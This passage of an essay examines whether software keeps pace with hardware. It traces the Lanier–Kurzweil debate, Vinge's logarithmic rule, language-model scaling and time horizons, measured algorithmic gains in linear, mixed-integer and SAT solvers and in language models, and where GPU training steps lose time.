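Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped that one fast-improving part of a system could get around these problems. For example, something like a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, might run on Linux and grow with Moore's law until it was clever enough to rewrite Linux. Lanier answered that in every known case, the parts of a system that can change quickly can't change very much. Germs soon evolve resistance to a drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome all these problems without new ideas that nobody could yet foresee. He left open whether the problems came from human error or from the nature of software.

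In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), Lanier added that computers could get bigger and faster without computer science improving at the same rate. He also distrusted extrapolation in general, writing that a dinosaur that looked at how much its ancestors had grown might have predicted descendants tall enough to touch the moon.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered Lanier on the same website in *One Half an Argument*, inviting him to try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old personal computer. He thought interfaces responded slowly mainly because users kept asking for more functions, and that faster hardware would soon remove the delays if they stopped. Luu's keypress timings support only part of this. The old machines did far less, but some of them responded faster than modern ones, and a faster processor would do little to reduce much of the modern delay.

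Kurzweil also denied that complex software has to be brittle. His examples were programs that land aircraft and programs that monitor patients in intensive care, both of which rarely fail. But Lanier had complained that it is hard to make software both reliable and easy to modify. Aircraft software is reliable partly because its makers change it rarely and test each change at great expense. Even so, in 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted on false readings from a single sensor.

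Lanier's description still fits where companies change software quickly. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a routine update. One part of its program expected 21 values but received 20, and the mismatch crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, leading airlines to cancel thousands of flights.

### Sixteen times against 17 million

Kurzweil accepted that programmers' productivity had grown more slowly than the performance of chips. Drawing on forty years of developing software, he estimated that productivity doubled about every six years, while the processing power available for a given price doubled about every year. At these rates, over 24 years productivity would increase by a factor of 16 (2⁴) and processing power per dollar by a factor of about 17 million (2²⁴).

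He supported the six-year doubling time with his own projects, in which teams of three or four people did in a few months what had taken a team of a dozen or more at least a year 25 years earlier. If "a few months" means three or four, the new teams used 9 to 16 person-months and the old team at least 144. That 9- to 16-fold gain implies a doubling every 6.3 to 7.9 years, so six years is slightly optimistic unless the old projects took somewhat longer than the minimum he gave. A six-year doubling time means growth of about 12% a year, close to the rate Capers Jones found for COBOL programs written with structured methods.

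This evidence is still Kurzweil's recollection of his own work. He had 25 more years of experience by the end of the period, and he decided which projects were comparable. Some of the gain may also come from using smaller teams, which spend less time on coordination.

The 17-million-fold improvement in the price of computing power and the 16-fold gain in programming productivity measure different things, so their ratio does not show that software had fallen behind by a factor of a million. Programming productivity limits how quickly people can write new programs, while the price of computing power limits how much calculation a program can do. A 16-fold gain in productivity would be far too small if building an intelligent machine meant writing a million times as much code, but slow growth in productivity might hardly matter if it meant running a fairly short program on far more hardware.

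### How much of the gain in speech recognition was hardware

Kurzweil's main example of progress in software was speech recognition, a field in which he had founded a company. He wrote that in 1985 a $5,000 program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The user had to pause between words and spend three hours training it, and it still made many mistakes. By 2001, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, recognized continuous speech, needed five minutes of training and was much more accurate.

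At Kurzweil's own rate of one doubling a year, a dollar also bought about 65,000 times as much computing power in 2001 as in 1985. The basic statistical method for speech recognition, hidden Markov models, dated from the 1970s. James and Janet Baker, who had helped introduce it to the field, founded Dragon Systems in 1982. Users of their 1990 dictation program still had to pause between words because personal computers weren't fast enough to work out where one word ended and the next began. Computers were fast enough by 1997, when Dragon released a program for continuous speech.

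The hundredfold fall in price is not a good measure of software quality either, because a company can charge much less for a program when it has many more customers, as Brooks had pointed out. Separating the contributions of hardware and software would require running the 1985 program on a 2001 computer and, if it fitted, the 2001 program on a 1985 computer, but Kurzweil reported no such test.

If hardware caused most of the improvement, the example is poor evidence that software had advanced. But that would also be a problem for Lanier's argument, because it would mean faster chips had made a decades-old method work well enough to sell.

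### Learning systems and brittleness

Kurzweil's most important reply was that the complexity of an intelligent program doesn't have to come from programmers. He worked on pattern recognition, where researchers used neural networks, Markov models and genetic algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by selection. These systems can behave in complicated ways that their designers didn't program and can't predict. He didn't think they were an easy shortcut, but thought they could grow more complex without becoming as brittle as a program of explicit rules.

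Suppose a programmer wants a computer to recognise handwritten letters. The programmer might write explicit rules saying that an "A" has two sloping lines and a bar, then add exceptions for people who leave out the bar or round off the top. Each new rule may conflict with any of the others. With a neural network, the programmer instead writes a procedure that compares the network's answers with the correct ones and slightly adjusts the network's numbers to reduce the errors. An unusual "A" will often still get a high score for "A", because no single rule decides the answer. Making the network bigger mostly means changing a few settings and adding examples and computing power.

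AI has developed largely in this way. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained on two gaming graphics cards, won a well-known image recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Its general design went back to the 1980s. Language models have followed the same pattern at a much larger scale. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had nearly the same design as GPT-2 from the year before, but its 175 billion adjustable numbers were more than 100 times as many. In 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy wrote a program that trains GPT-2 in about 1,000 lines of C.

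This also partly answers Lanier's point about fast and slow layers. Companies mostly train and run neural networks on Linux, as his colleagues imagined, and the networks learned to write essays and computer programs without first having to rewrite the operating system, which stayed much the same.

However, neural networks also have weaknesses. In 2013 researchers found that they could make a network misidentify a picture by changing it in ways too small for people to notice. Training a large model on thousands of chips takes far more ordinary software than Karpathy's thousand lines, and that software has all the brittleness that Lanier described.

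### Vinge's logarithmic rule

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who had taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, expressed the pessimistic view as a formula. He had popularised the idea of a technological singularity, the point at which people create minds that surpass their own and the future becomes very hard to predict. He thought this was the most likely future barring a catastrophe, but he also considered how it might fail to happen. In two talks, Vinge (2005) proposed a counterpart to Moore's law and credited it to Murphy. It states that the maximum possible effectiveness of a software system is proportional to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, by which he meant its speed, bandwidth and memory capacity.

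If H is how many times more powerful the hardware is than some starting machine, and k is a constant, the rule is

effectiveness = k × log₁₀ H

Each tenfold gain in hardware adds the same amount, k, to effectiveness, whatever the starting machine. A thousandfold gain therefore adds 3k, and a millionfold gain adds 6k. The second factor of a thousand doubles what the first achieved, and a third would raise the total by half, to 9k. These ratios depend on the starting machine. Measured from a machine 1,000 times weaker, the same step from a thousandfold to a millionfold gain takes effectiveness from 6k to 9k. If hardware improves exponentially, effectiveness rises linearly.

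The rule is exactly right for some programs. For example, it holds for a program that tries every combination of n choices, if n measures its effectiveness, because each doubling of speed adds one choice. Chess programs come close to following the rule. Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten plotted their Elo ratings, the standard measure of a player's strength, on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. The ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithm performance both grew exponentially.

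Felten reports in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that some readers objected that a steady rise in Elo is really exponential growth in quality. Both sides could be right because of how Elo is defined. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time, which makes the odds about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8 again. A program that gains 1,000 points over its predecessor has odds of about 316 to 1 of beating it. The odds of beating a given opponent therefore grow exponentially when the rating rises in a straight line.

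### Testing the rule on language models

Language models offer a better test of Vinge's rule, because researchers have measured how they improve with more computation. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published a formula for a language model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. When developers divide computation well between a larger model and more training, the loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computation used in training. A thousandfold increase in computation reduces the loss to 71% of its original value, and a millionfold increase to 50%.

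Under Vinge's rule, the millionfold increase should improve effectiveness twice as much as the thousandfold increase. Whether it does depends on how one converts loss into a measure of effectiveness.

| Measure of effectiveness | Gain from 1,000 times the computation | Gain from 1,000,000 times | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the loss | 29% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Fall in the logarithm of the loss | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
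| Rise in 1 divided by the loss | 41% | 100% | 2.4 |

The same models improve more slowly than Vinge's rule predicts, exactly as it predicts, or faster, depending on the row of the table. Later research found that the loss also cannot fall below a certain level, because nobody can predict text perfectly, so the gains in the table must eventually shrink.

None of these measures shows how useful a model is to anyone. METR, a research group that tests AI models, uses a more practical measure called a time horizon, which is its estimate of how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time. In 2025 METR put the time horizon at about 2 seconds for GPT-2, 9 seconds for GPT-3 and 5 minutes for GPT-4. By outside estimates, GPT-3 took roughly 150 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and GPT-4 took about 70 times as much as GPT-3.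 If the time horizon followed Vinge's rule, it should have grown by about 6 seconds from GPT-3 to GPT-4, slightly less than the 7 seconds it gained from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but it grew by nearly 5 minutes.

Small improvements in accuracy can produce large gains on this measure. Felten noted in *Singularity Skepticism 4* that people often judge AI systems by their error rate. Suppose a model gets each step of a task wrong with probability e and can't recover from a mistake. Its chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to one half at about 0.69/e steps. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it increases the number of steps the model can complete half the time from about 69 to about 690. Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so this is only a rough explanation.

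The time horizon has kept rising. It more than doubled between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months apart. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that if hours are the right unit, this step was bigger than all earlier progress in AI combined. But the essay notes that the horizon is roughly an exponential function of a model's total score on METR's tasks, so a steady rise in the score produces an exponential rise in hours. Another index of AI capability, the ECI, has risen in a nearly straight line. By late 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

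Vinge wanted to know whether machines would come to do the intellectual work of people. The length of the tasks they can complete seems a better measure of that than loss, and on that measure his rule has failed so far. However, better training methods also contributed to the progress between GPT-2 and GPT-4, so it wasn't all due to computing power. Also, Vinge's rule strictly limits the best possible software for a given machine. If early language models were far below that limit, rapid progress could simply mean that programmers were getting closer to it. Nobody knows how good the best possible software would be, so the rule is very hard to refute.

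### The Age of Failed Dreams

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described what the world might look like if nobody ever worked out how to write the software for advanced AI. In this scenario, which he called the "Age of Failed Dreams", ambitious software projects fail so badly that their owners have to abandon them, and some fully automatic systems fail disastrously. Demand for more powerful hardware falls because nobody can make proper use of it, so manufacturers slow down even though no physical barrier stops them. Materials research then stagnates for lack of better computers. Data storage and other simple, regular hardware keep improving the longest, so people end up with excellent entertainment and enormous databases, but no software that can make full use of the data.

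Some large projects had already failed in this way. Long Now's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), a summary of the talk, mentions the FBI, the US tax authority and air traffic control. Failures have continued. In 2012, for example, the US Air Force cancelled a logistics system after spending about $1 billion on it.

But these failures didn't reduce the demand for hardware, as the rest of Vinge's scenario required. Nvidia's sales of data-centre products rose from $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to $115 billion in the year to January 2025, mainly because AI developers wanted as many of its chips as they could get. Growth in clock rates did slow, but for the physical reasons that Vinge's scenario excluded. Software has also made good use of some large databases. AlphaFold, a neural network from DeepMind, learned from about 170,000 known protein structures to predict the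 shapes of others, and two of its developers shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024.

Vinge came closer in the scenario he thought more likely. In the first of his 2005 talks, he suggested that programming might become a matter of training or teaching. He also expected software so wasteful that the worst programmers of 2005 would seem frugal by comparison. Both predictions fairly describe large language models, which learn from examples and may do hundreds of billions of calculations to produce a single word.

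### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made a different argument about software in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (October 2011). They doubted Kurzweil's forecast that a singularity would come by about 2045. They thought running existing software faster would not be enough, and argued that scientists would need to understand human thinking deeply before they could write software that matched people. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow this down, because the further scientists get in understanding a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They also argued that breakthroughs come at irregular intervals.

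Allen and Greaves compared the problem to simulating how a bird flies. As Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports, they argued that a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy wouldn't be enough, because one would also have to know how the parts work together.

*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, breaks Allen's argument into three possible routes to the software: understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain in enough detail that it works, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts found his evidence too thin to settle the matter, since slow progress and a long way to go don't establish whether it will take more or less than 34 years.

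Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen didn't seem to have read his 2005 book, written partly to answer the charge that software was "stuck in the mud". His main argument against the complexity brake, quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post about the exchange, was that the brain's design can't contain more information than the genome, which he put at tens of millions of bytes after removing repetition. Since the brain has around 100 trillion connections, he concluded that it must consist largely of repeated patterns, such as the billion or so pattern recognisers he believed were in the cortex. Learning adds a great deal of information afterwards, but he argued that AI systems can learn too.

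The genome suggests that a short design can produce a complicated mind, and the small programs that train language models are consistent with this. But a program's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain's design. The blog post makes a related complaint, that Kurzweil seemed to expect people to solve every hard problem because they had solved hard problems before.

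It is too early to judge the forecast for 2045, but Allen and Greaves have been right about neuroscience so far. In 2001 Kurzweil thought it conservative to expect detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, and by 2005 he had shortened the estimate to twenty. That deadline passed in 2025 without such models. The first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain appeared in 2024, and that brain has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

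They were wrong to assume that AI would have to wait for this understanding. Researchers built systems from scratch and trained them to write, translate and program without first explaining how people do these things. They still only partly understand how the systems work. Kurzweil thought copying the brain was the most promising route, but in his 2001 essay he also described training large neural networks to understand language. He expected that computers would be able to read on their own by the second decade of the century, and that people would then have them read all of the world's literature. In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on hundreds of billions of words from books and the web.

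## 2010–2026: Measured progress in algorithms, from solvers to language models

Lanier and Kurzweil argued about software progress mostly from programs they remembered using. There is better evidence for programs that solve well-defined mathematical problems, because researchers can run old versions on new computers. This evidence is also the strongest against the idea that software in general has stagnated. In 2010 a council of senior scientists that advises the US president wrote that in many areas the gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" even those from faster processors.

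An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem, independent of the programming language or machine. To find a name in a sorted list of a million, a program can check the names one by one, which may take a million steps, or it can repeatedly halve the part of the list that might contain the name, which takes about 20. Leiserson's matrix program, by contrast, became far faster while doing essentially the same additions and multiplications.

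Sherry and Thompson (2021) pointed out in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* that the council relied on a single example, programs called linear solvers.

### Old and new solvers on the same computer

A factory deciding how much of each product to make with limited labour and materials can state the problem as a linear program. A solver then finds the most profitable quantities within those limits. In a mixed-integer program, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft on a route. Airlines, power companies and manufacturers use these programs for planning.

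Requiring whole-number answers makes the problem much harder. A solver usually starts by ignoring that requirement. If the answer is 2.5 aircraft, it splits the problem into one case with at most two aircraft and another with at least three, and keeps splitting. It drops any case that can't beat the best solution it has found so far. The number of cases can still grow exponentially, so most improvements to these solvers reduce that number. For example, a solver can add constraints that rule out fractional answers but no whole-number ones.

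*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) measured the gains from hardware and algorithms separately. The same solver from around 2001 ran about 20 times as fast on a modern Intel processor as on an 870 MHz Pentium III. To measure the gain from algorithms, the paper compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one on each problem, running both on the modern processor. The new solvers were about nine times as fast on linear programs and 50 times as fast on mixed-integer programs.

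Over twenty years, better algorithms and faster hardware together made solvers about 180 times faster for linear programs and 1,000 times faster for mixed-integer programs. Algorithms alone gave a ninefold speedup for linear programs, or about 12% a year, and a 50-fold speedup for mixed-integer programs, or 22% a year. Hardware gave a speedup of about 20-fold, so algorithms contributed more than hardware to mixed-integer solving but less to linear programming.

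Individual problems differed widely from the averages. One took 411 seconds with an old solver on the Pentium and 0.03 seconds with a new solver on the modern machine, largely because the number of cases fell from 687,056 to 915. Another took about two seconds with either solver on the modern machine, so twenty years of work on algorithms had not made it noticeably faster to solve.

They also leave out the most impressive result. In a standard collection of 240 problems, 149 were too hard for any of the old solvers to finish within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers finished these in 104 seconds on average. Nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed, so their speedup can't be calculated. Koch and colleagues showed that by changing the time limit and the penalty for unfinished problems, they could get an overall "speedup" anywhere from 37-fold to 8,125-fold.

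Robert Bixby, who helped found the companies behind two leading solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, concluded that in about a decade faster machines had sped up linear programming a thousandfold and better algorithms had sped it up by another factor of a thousand. For mixed-integer programs, *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites a 780,000-fold gain from better solvers alone between 1991 and 2015. Yet Andrea Lodi found an average speedup of only 68 times between the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX. If the two figures were comparable, solvers would have become more than 11,000 times as fast between 2007 and 2015, whereas another comparison found less than a fivefold gain between 2002 and 2012. Lodi stopped each run after 30,000 seconds, by which time the 1991 version had solved only 15% of the problems. Much of the discrepancy probably comes from how each study treated problems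 that were not solved within the time limit.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that Gurobi's chief executive, who had an incentive to show progress, designed and analysed one 21-year comparison. Developers also tune their solvers on the standard collections, which makes newer versions look better than they are, a problem Koch and colleagues also had.

They expected diminishing returns because each new idea helped a smaller share of problems. They also saw new hardware becoming a poorer match for the algorithms. Extra processor cores let a solver work on more cases at once, but better algorithms leave fewer cases to work on. In 2020 none of the leading solvers used GPUs, the graphics chips on which most AI models run. Developers have since used them more effectively for linear programs, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial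 Optimization* (2026).

### Two decades of SAT solvers

A SAT solver tries to assign true or false to each variable in a list so that a set of conditions all hold. Chip makers use these solvers to check designs for errors. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared advances in software with advances in hardware. They ran three solvers from 2016–2019 on a computer from 1999, and three solvers from 1996–2003 on a computer from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

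| Average number of problems solved | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old machine did slightly better on average than old software on the new one. But each team solved 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one of its solvers finished.

In the table, new hardware alone added 27 solved problems and new software alone added 41, but both together added 138, so it is hard to divide the credit between them. Fichte and colleagues suspected that some modern solvers did poorly on the old machine because their developers had tuned them for modern hardware. The winner of a 2019 solver competition solved 195 problems on the new computer and only 77 on the old one. Counting solved problems also exaggerates the combined effect, because a solver that needs 16 minutes for a problem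 scores the same as one that needs a year.

Much of the progress in solver software came from one idea. In the late 1990s, solvers began to analyse each dead end, work out which choices had caused it, and add a condition that ruled out the same combination elsewhere. Fichte and colleagues compared this method with the older one using solvers that Donald Knuth had written in the same style. On the 2019 computer, with a preprocessing step, the older method solved 45 problems and the newer one 104. On the 1999 computer, the newer method solved only 31, fewer than the older method solved on the 2019 computer, so twenty years of hardware progress could make more difference than a major new idea.

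### How uneven the gains are

Solvers might be unusual. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked more widely and found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. According to MIRI, the research institute that published the study, it covered factoring, mixed-integer programming, SAT solving, physics simulations, chess and Go programs, and parts of machine learning. These six areas are a small, non-random sample. AI Impacts notes that mixed-integer programming had attracted attention because it had improved so much, and that progress on other optimisation problems was less consistent.

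It is odd that algorithms have improved at a similar rate to hardware, since different people work on them. The economist Robin Hanson suggested on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that there are always plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, but researchers can't try most of them until computers are fast enough. If so, slower progress in hardware would eventually slow progress in algorithms.

Sherry and Thompson made the broadest survey, covering 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They grouped the algorithms into 113 families, each made up of exact algorithms for one problem. They counted an improvement only if it made the worst-case number of steps grow more slowly with the size of the input. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, but 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone replaced an exponential-time algorithm with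 a far faster one.

The results depend heavily on n, because a method whose steps grow more slowly gains more on larger inputs.

| Size of problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

These yearly averages don't show that progress has continued since the 1970s. For example, the algorithms in one family arrange entries in a tree so that the most common searches are the quickest. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Knuth found one that takes about n² steps, and in the same year T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker found one for a simpler version of the problem that takes about n log n steps, which nobody has since beaten. All of this improvement came in one year, but averaging it over several decades makes it look like rapid yearly growth. Sherry and Thompson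 found that researchers improved 34% of the known families in the 1970s and a smaller share in each later period. Some algorithms had reached their theoretical limit by then, and researchers may also have moved on to methods that give approximate answers.

The survey also misses much of what Koch and colleagues measured. A mixed-integer solver can still take exponential time in the worst case, so the survey would barely reflect a 50-fold speedup on the problems companies actually have.

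### Estimates for language models

For language models, algorithmic progress means that training a model to a given level of capability takes less computation over time. Retraining today's largest models with the methods of five years ago would be too expensive, so researchers mostly estimate the reduction statistically.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first used 1,324 test scores to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability, C, depends on the number of operations used to train it, F, as follows:

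C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with computation, and b is the quality of the training methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, since Meta used the same methods for every size in a generation. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. That adds as much capability as multiplying the computation, F, by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so each year developers needed about a sixth as much computation as the year before to reach the same level.

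This estimate is very uncertain because k comes from only 12 models. Using the k from Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold gain a year, and using the k from Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain. The full range runs from no gain to 50-fold.

The leading models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year in total, so on the central estimate better methods accounted for slightly more than half of the gain. Most of the rest came from bigger training runs. Our World in Data reports that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, which reflects higher spending as well as better chips.

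Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, and arrives at 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls after a model first reaches that level. The higher figure depends heavily on models such as Grok 3, whose developers probably made up for inefficient methods by using more computation, so later models could easily match them with much less.

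How much computation an improvement saves can also depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They tested the main innovations on small models and added others from the literature, but together these explained less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the remaining gain they could explain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use and whose advantage grows with model size. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay that draws on this work, mentions another gain from 2022, when developers corrected a mistaken rule for setting up training runs of a given size.

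Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates scale dependence with invented numbers. A new design might save only about 10% in a run of 10²⁰ operations but make a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A developer whose computing power stopped growing would gain much less from such designs. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for scale dependence, so they assumed that gains are the same at every scale.

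Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a small-scale crossed experiment on language models like the one Fichte and colleagues ran on solvers. They combined the best public training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the best public training data of each year. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the estimates for large models. The gain from methods alone is 24% a year, close to the 22% for mixed-integer solvers. It is debatable whether the gain from data counts as progress in software, because some of it came from better programs for filtering web pages and some from collecting more pages.

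In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate the computation used to train the newest models by more than they do for older ones, then calculations like that of Ho and colleagues underestimate the contribution of algorithms. Kaplan still thought that computing power was perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which fits Hanson's suggestion.

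### The algorithms AI found in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 AI systems also found faster algorithms for some of the most studied problems in computer science. OpenAI's AI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, the widely held assumption that solving the worst cases of 3-SAT must take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the version of SAT in which each condition involves three variables. OpenAI also released a partly computer-checked proof that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^(9/4) operations for large n, and no fewer. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that most researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

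These results may not make working programs much faster, because they describe how the number of steps grows with input size n and leave out constant factors. A method that takes 1,000n steps is faster than one that takes n² steps only when n exceeds 1,000. Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" if it is faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice. In *What AI math is like*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) writes that most of the new results appear to be galactic, though not all.

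The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, is a good test case because so many programs use it, including those in MRI scanners, phones and audio software. They rely on the fast Fourier transform, which dates from 1965 and takes about n log n steps for n samples. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved about n√(log n) steps are enough. In *Faster Fourier Transform* (2026), the mathematician John D. Cook wrote that an earlier, smaller improvement beat the old method only in a "VERY theoretical sense".

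For a signal with n = 2³⁰ samples, or about a billion, the base-2 logarithm of n is 30 and its square root is about 5.5. Ignoring constant factors, replacing log n with its square root therefore divides the number of steps by 30/5.5, or about 5.5. The new method would be slower if each of its steps took ten times as long as a step of the old one. To make up for steps that took 100 times as long, log n would have to be 10,000, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ samples is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

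The proof also covers only arithmetic, not the time it takes to fetch numbers from memory. Leiserson's slowest loop order took about 17 times as long as his fastest, though both did exactly the same arithmetic. Few programs compute only Fourier transforms. If a program spends half its time on them, making them 5.5 times as fast makes the whole program 1.7 times as fast.

For matrices the possible saving looks much larger. With Leiserson's 4,096 rows and columns, n^(9/4) is 512 times smaller than n³. But an algorithm from 1990 already promised a saving of about 180 times by the same reckoning, and Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation of it or its successors, because the constant factors are so large. (They found that this is rare. In most of the families they could check, constant factors had not grown.)

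Theory was already a poor guide to practice for 3-SAT. The solvers that Fichte and colleagues tested can take exponential time on some problems, but they are fast on many that people need to solve. Linear programming has a similar history. The simplex method sometimes takes exponential time. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the newer ellipsoid method never does. Despite serious attempts, nobody has made the ellipsoid method perform well in practice, according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), and solvers went on using simplex. But in 1984 Narendra Karmarkar found a different method with the same kind of guarantee, and methods derived from it are now standard in commercial solvers. Someone may similarly find a practical algorithm related to one of those from 2026.

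### Specialised algorithms and everyday programs

Gains in solvers and language models refute the claim that software doesn't improve. They also weaken Lanier's argument that programming techniques can't keep up with hardware, since mixed-integer solvers gained more from algorithms than from twenty years of faster chips. They are much weaker evidence about operating systems, languages and ordinary applications. Compilers, for instance, have added only a few per cent a year to program speed.

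One reason is that many algorithms in everyday programs had little room to improve. Sorting a list of n items by comparing them takes about n log n comparisons in the worst case, and merge sort, which John von Neumann described in 1945, already achieves that. A file manager that sorts by an old method therefore isn't evidence of stagnation, and a better algorithm wouldn't make it much faster.

Everyday programs also spend much of their time on work that a better algorithm doesn't speed up, such as the handoffs that follow a keypress or the overhead that the Meltdown fix added to system calls. Solver developers also have an unusually clear target, since everyone agrees on the right answer and faster is always better. Operating system developers have to trade speed against security and compatibility with old programs.

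Solvers do affect programming productivity, though, for people whose problems fit them. A planner states the limits and the goal, and doesn't have to write a method for finding the answer. Koch and colleagues write that in 2001 someone with an arbitrary mixed-integer problem would have been pleasantly surprised if a solver could handle it, and that by 2020 they would be unpleasantly surprised if none could.

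## 2017–2026: How much of an AI chip's speed its software delivers

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations an AI model needs. The chip and the software that keeps it supplied with work determine how long those operations take. Large training runs typically reach a fifth to a half of the chips' advertised arithmetic speed. Better software could recover some of the rest, but part of the gap comes from the hardware.

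### Where a training step loses time

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a training step, the model predicts each token in a batch of text from the ones before it. The training program then works out how to change the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers, also called weights) to reduce the errors.

Researchers usually write the model in Python, using a framework such as PyTorch. When the program reaches a matrix multiplication, the framework chooses a GPU kernel, a small program that runs one operation on the chip, and adds it to a queue. The chip works through the queue while Python, which runs on an ordinary processor, moves on to the next line. Python's slowness doesn't hold up the chip as long as the queue never runs empty.

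The queue of launched kernels can run empty when the GPU kernels are short. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) tested a short operation in 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip can do faster than 16-bit. When the launches were recorded in advance and replayed as a unit, the 8-bit version was more than twice as fast as the 16-bit one. When Python launched each kernel separately, the 8-bit version was slower, because launch overhead cancelled the benefit of the faster arithmetic. The team didn't use recorded launches for training, because a recording always uses the same memory locations and a large run has several batches in progress at once. Nvidia's training software, Megatron Core, gives each batch its own copy of the recording. Its developers reported a gain of about 10% for roughly 7 GB of extra memory.

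Memory traffic is a bigger problem. Nvidia's B200 chip can do 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but its main memory supplies only 8 trillion bytes per second, or 4 trillion 16-bit numbers. To keep the arithmetic units busy, a program has to use each number it fetches in about 560 operations. Multiplying large matrices does this easily, but models also contain many simple steps, such as adding two lists of numbers, that don't.

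Large models don't fit on one chip, so the chips also have to exchange data. Tao and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks called experts. In a test on four chips, moving tokens to their experts and back took 14.8% of the training time. By Amdahl's law, doing all of this during other work would have made training 17% faster. They split each batch in half so that the chips could compute on one half while moving the other, but training became only 1% faster. The transfers and the calculations competed for the same parts of the chip, so the transfers took about twice as long and the matrix multiplications took 20% longer.

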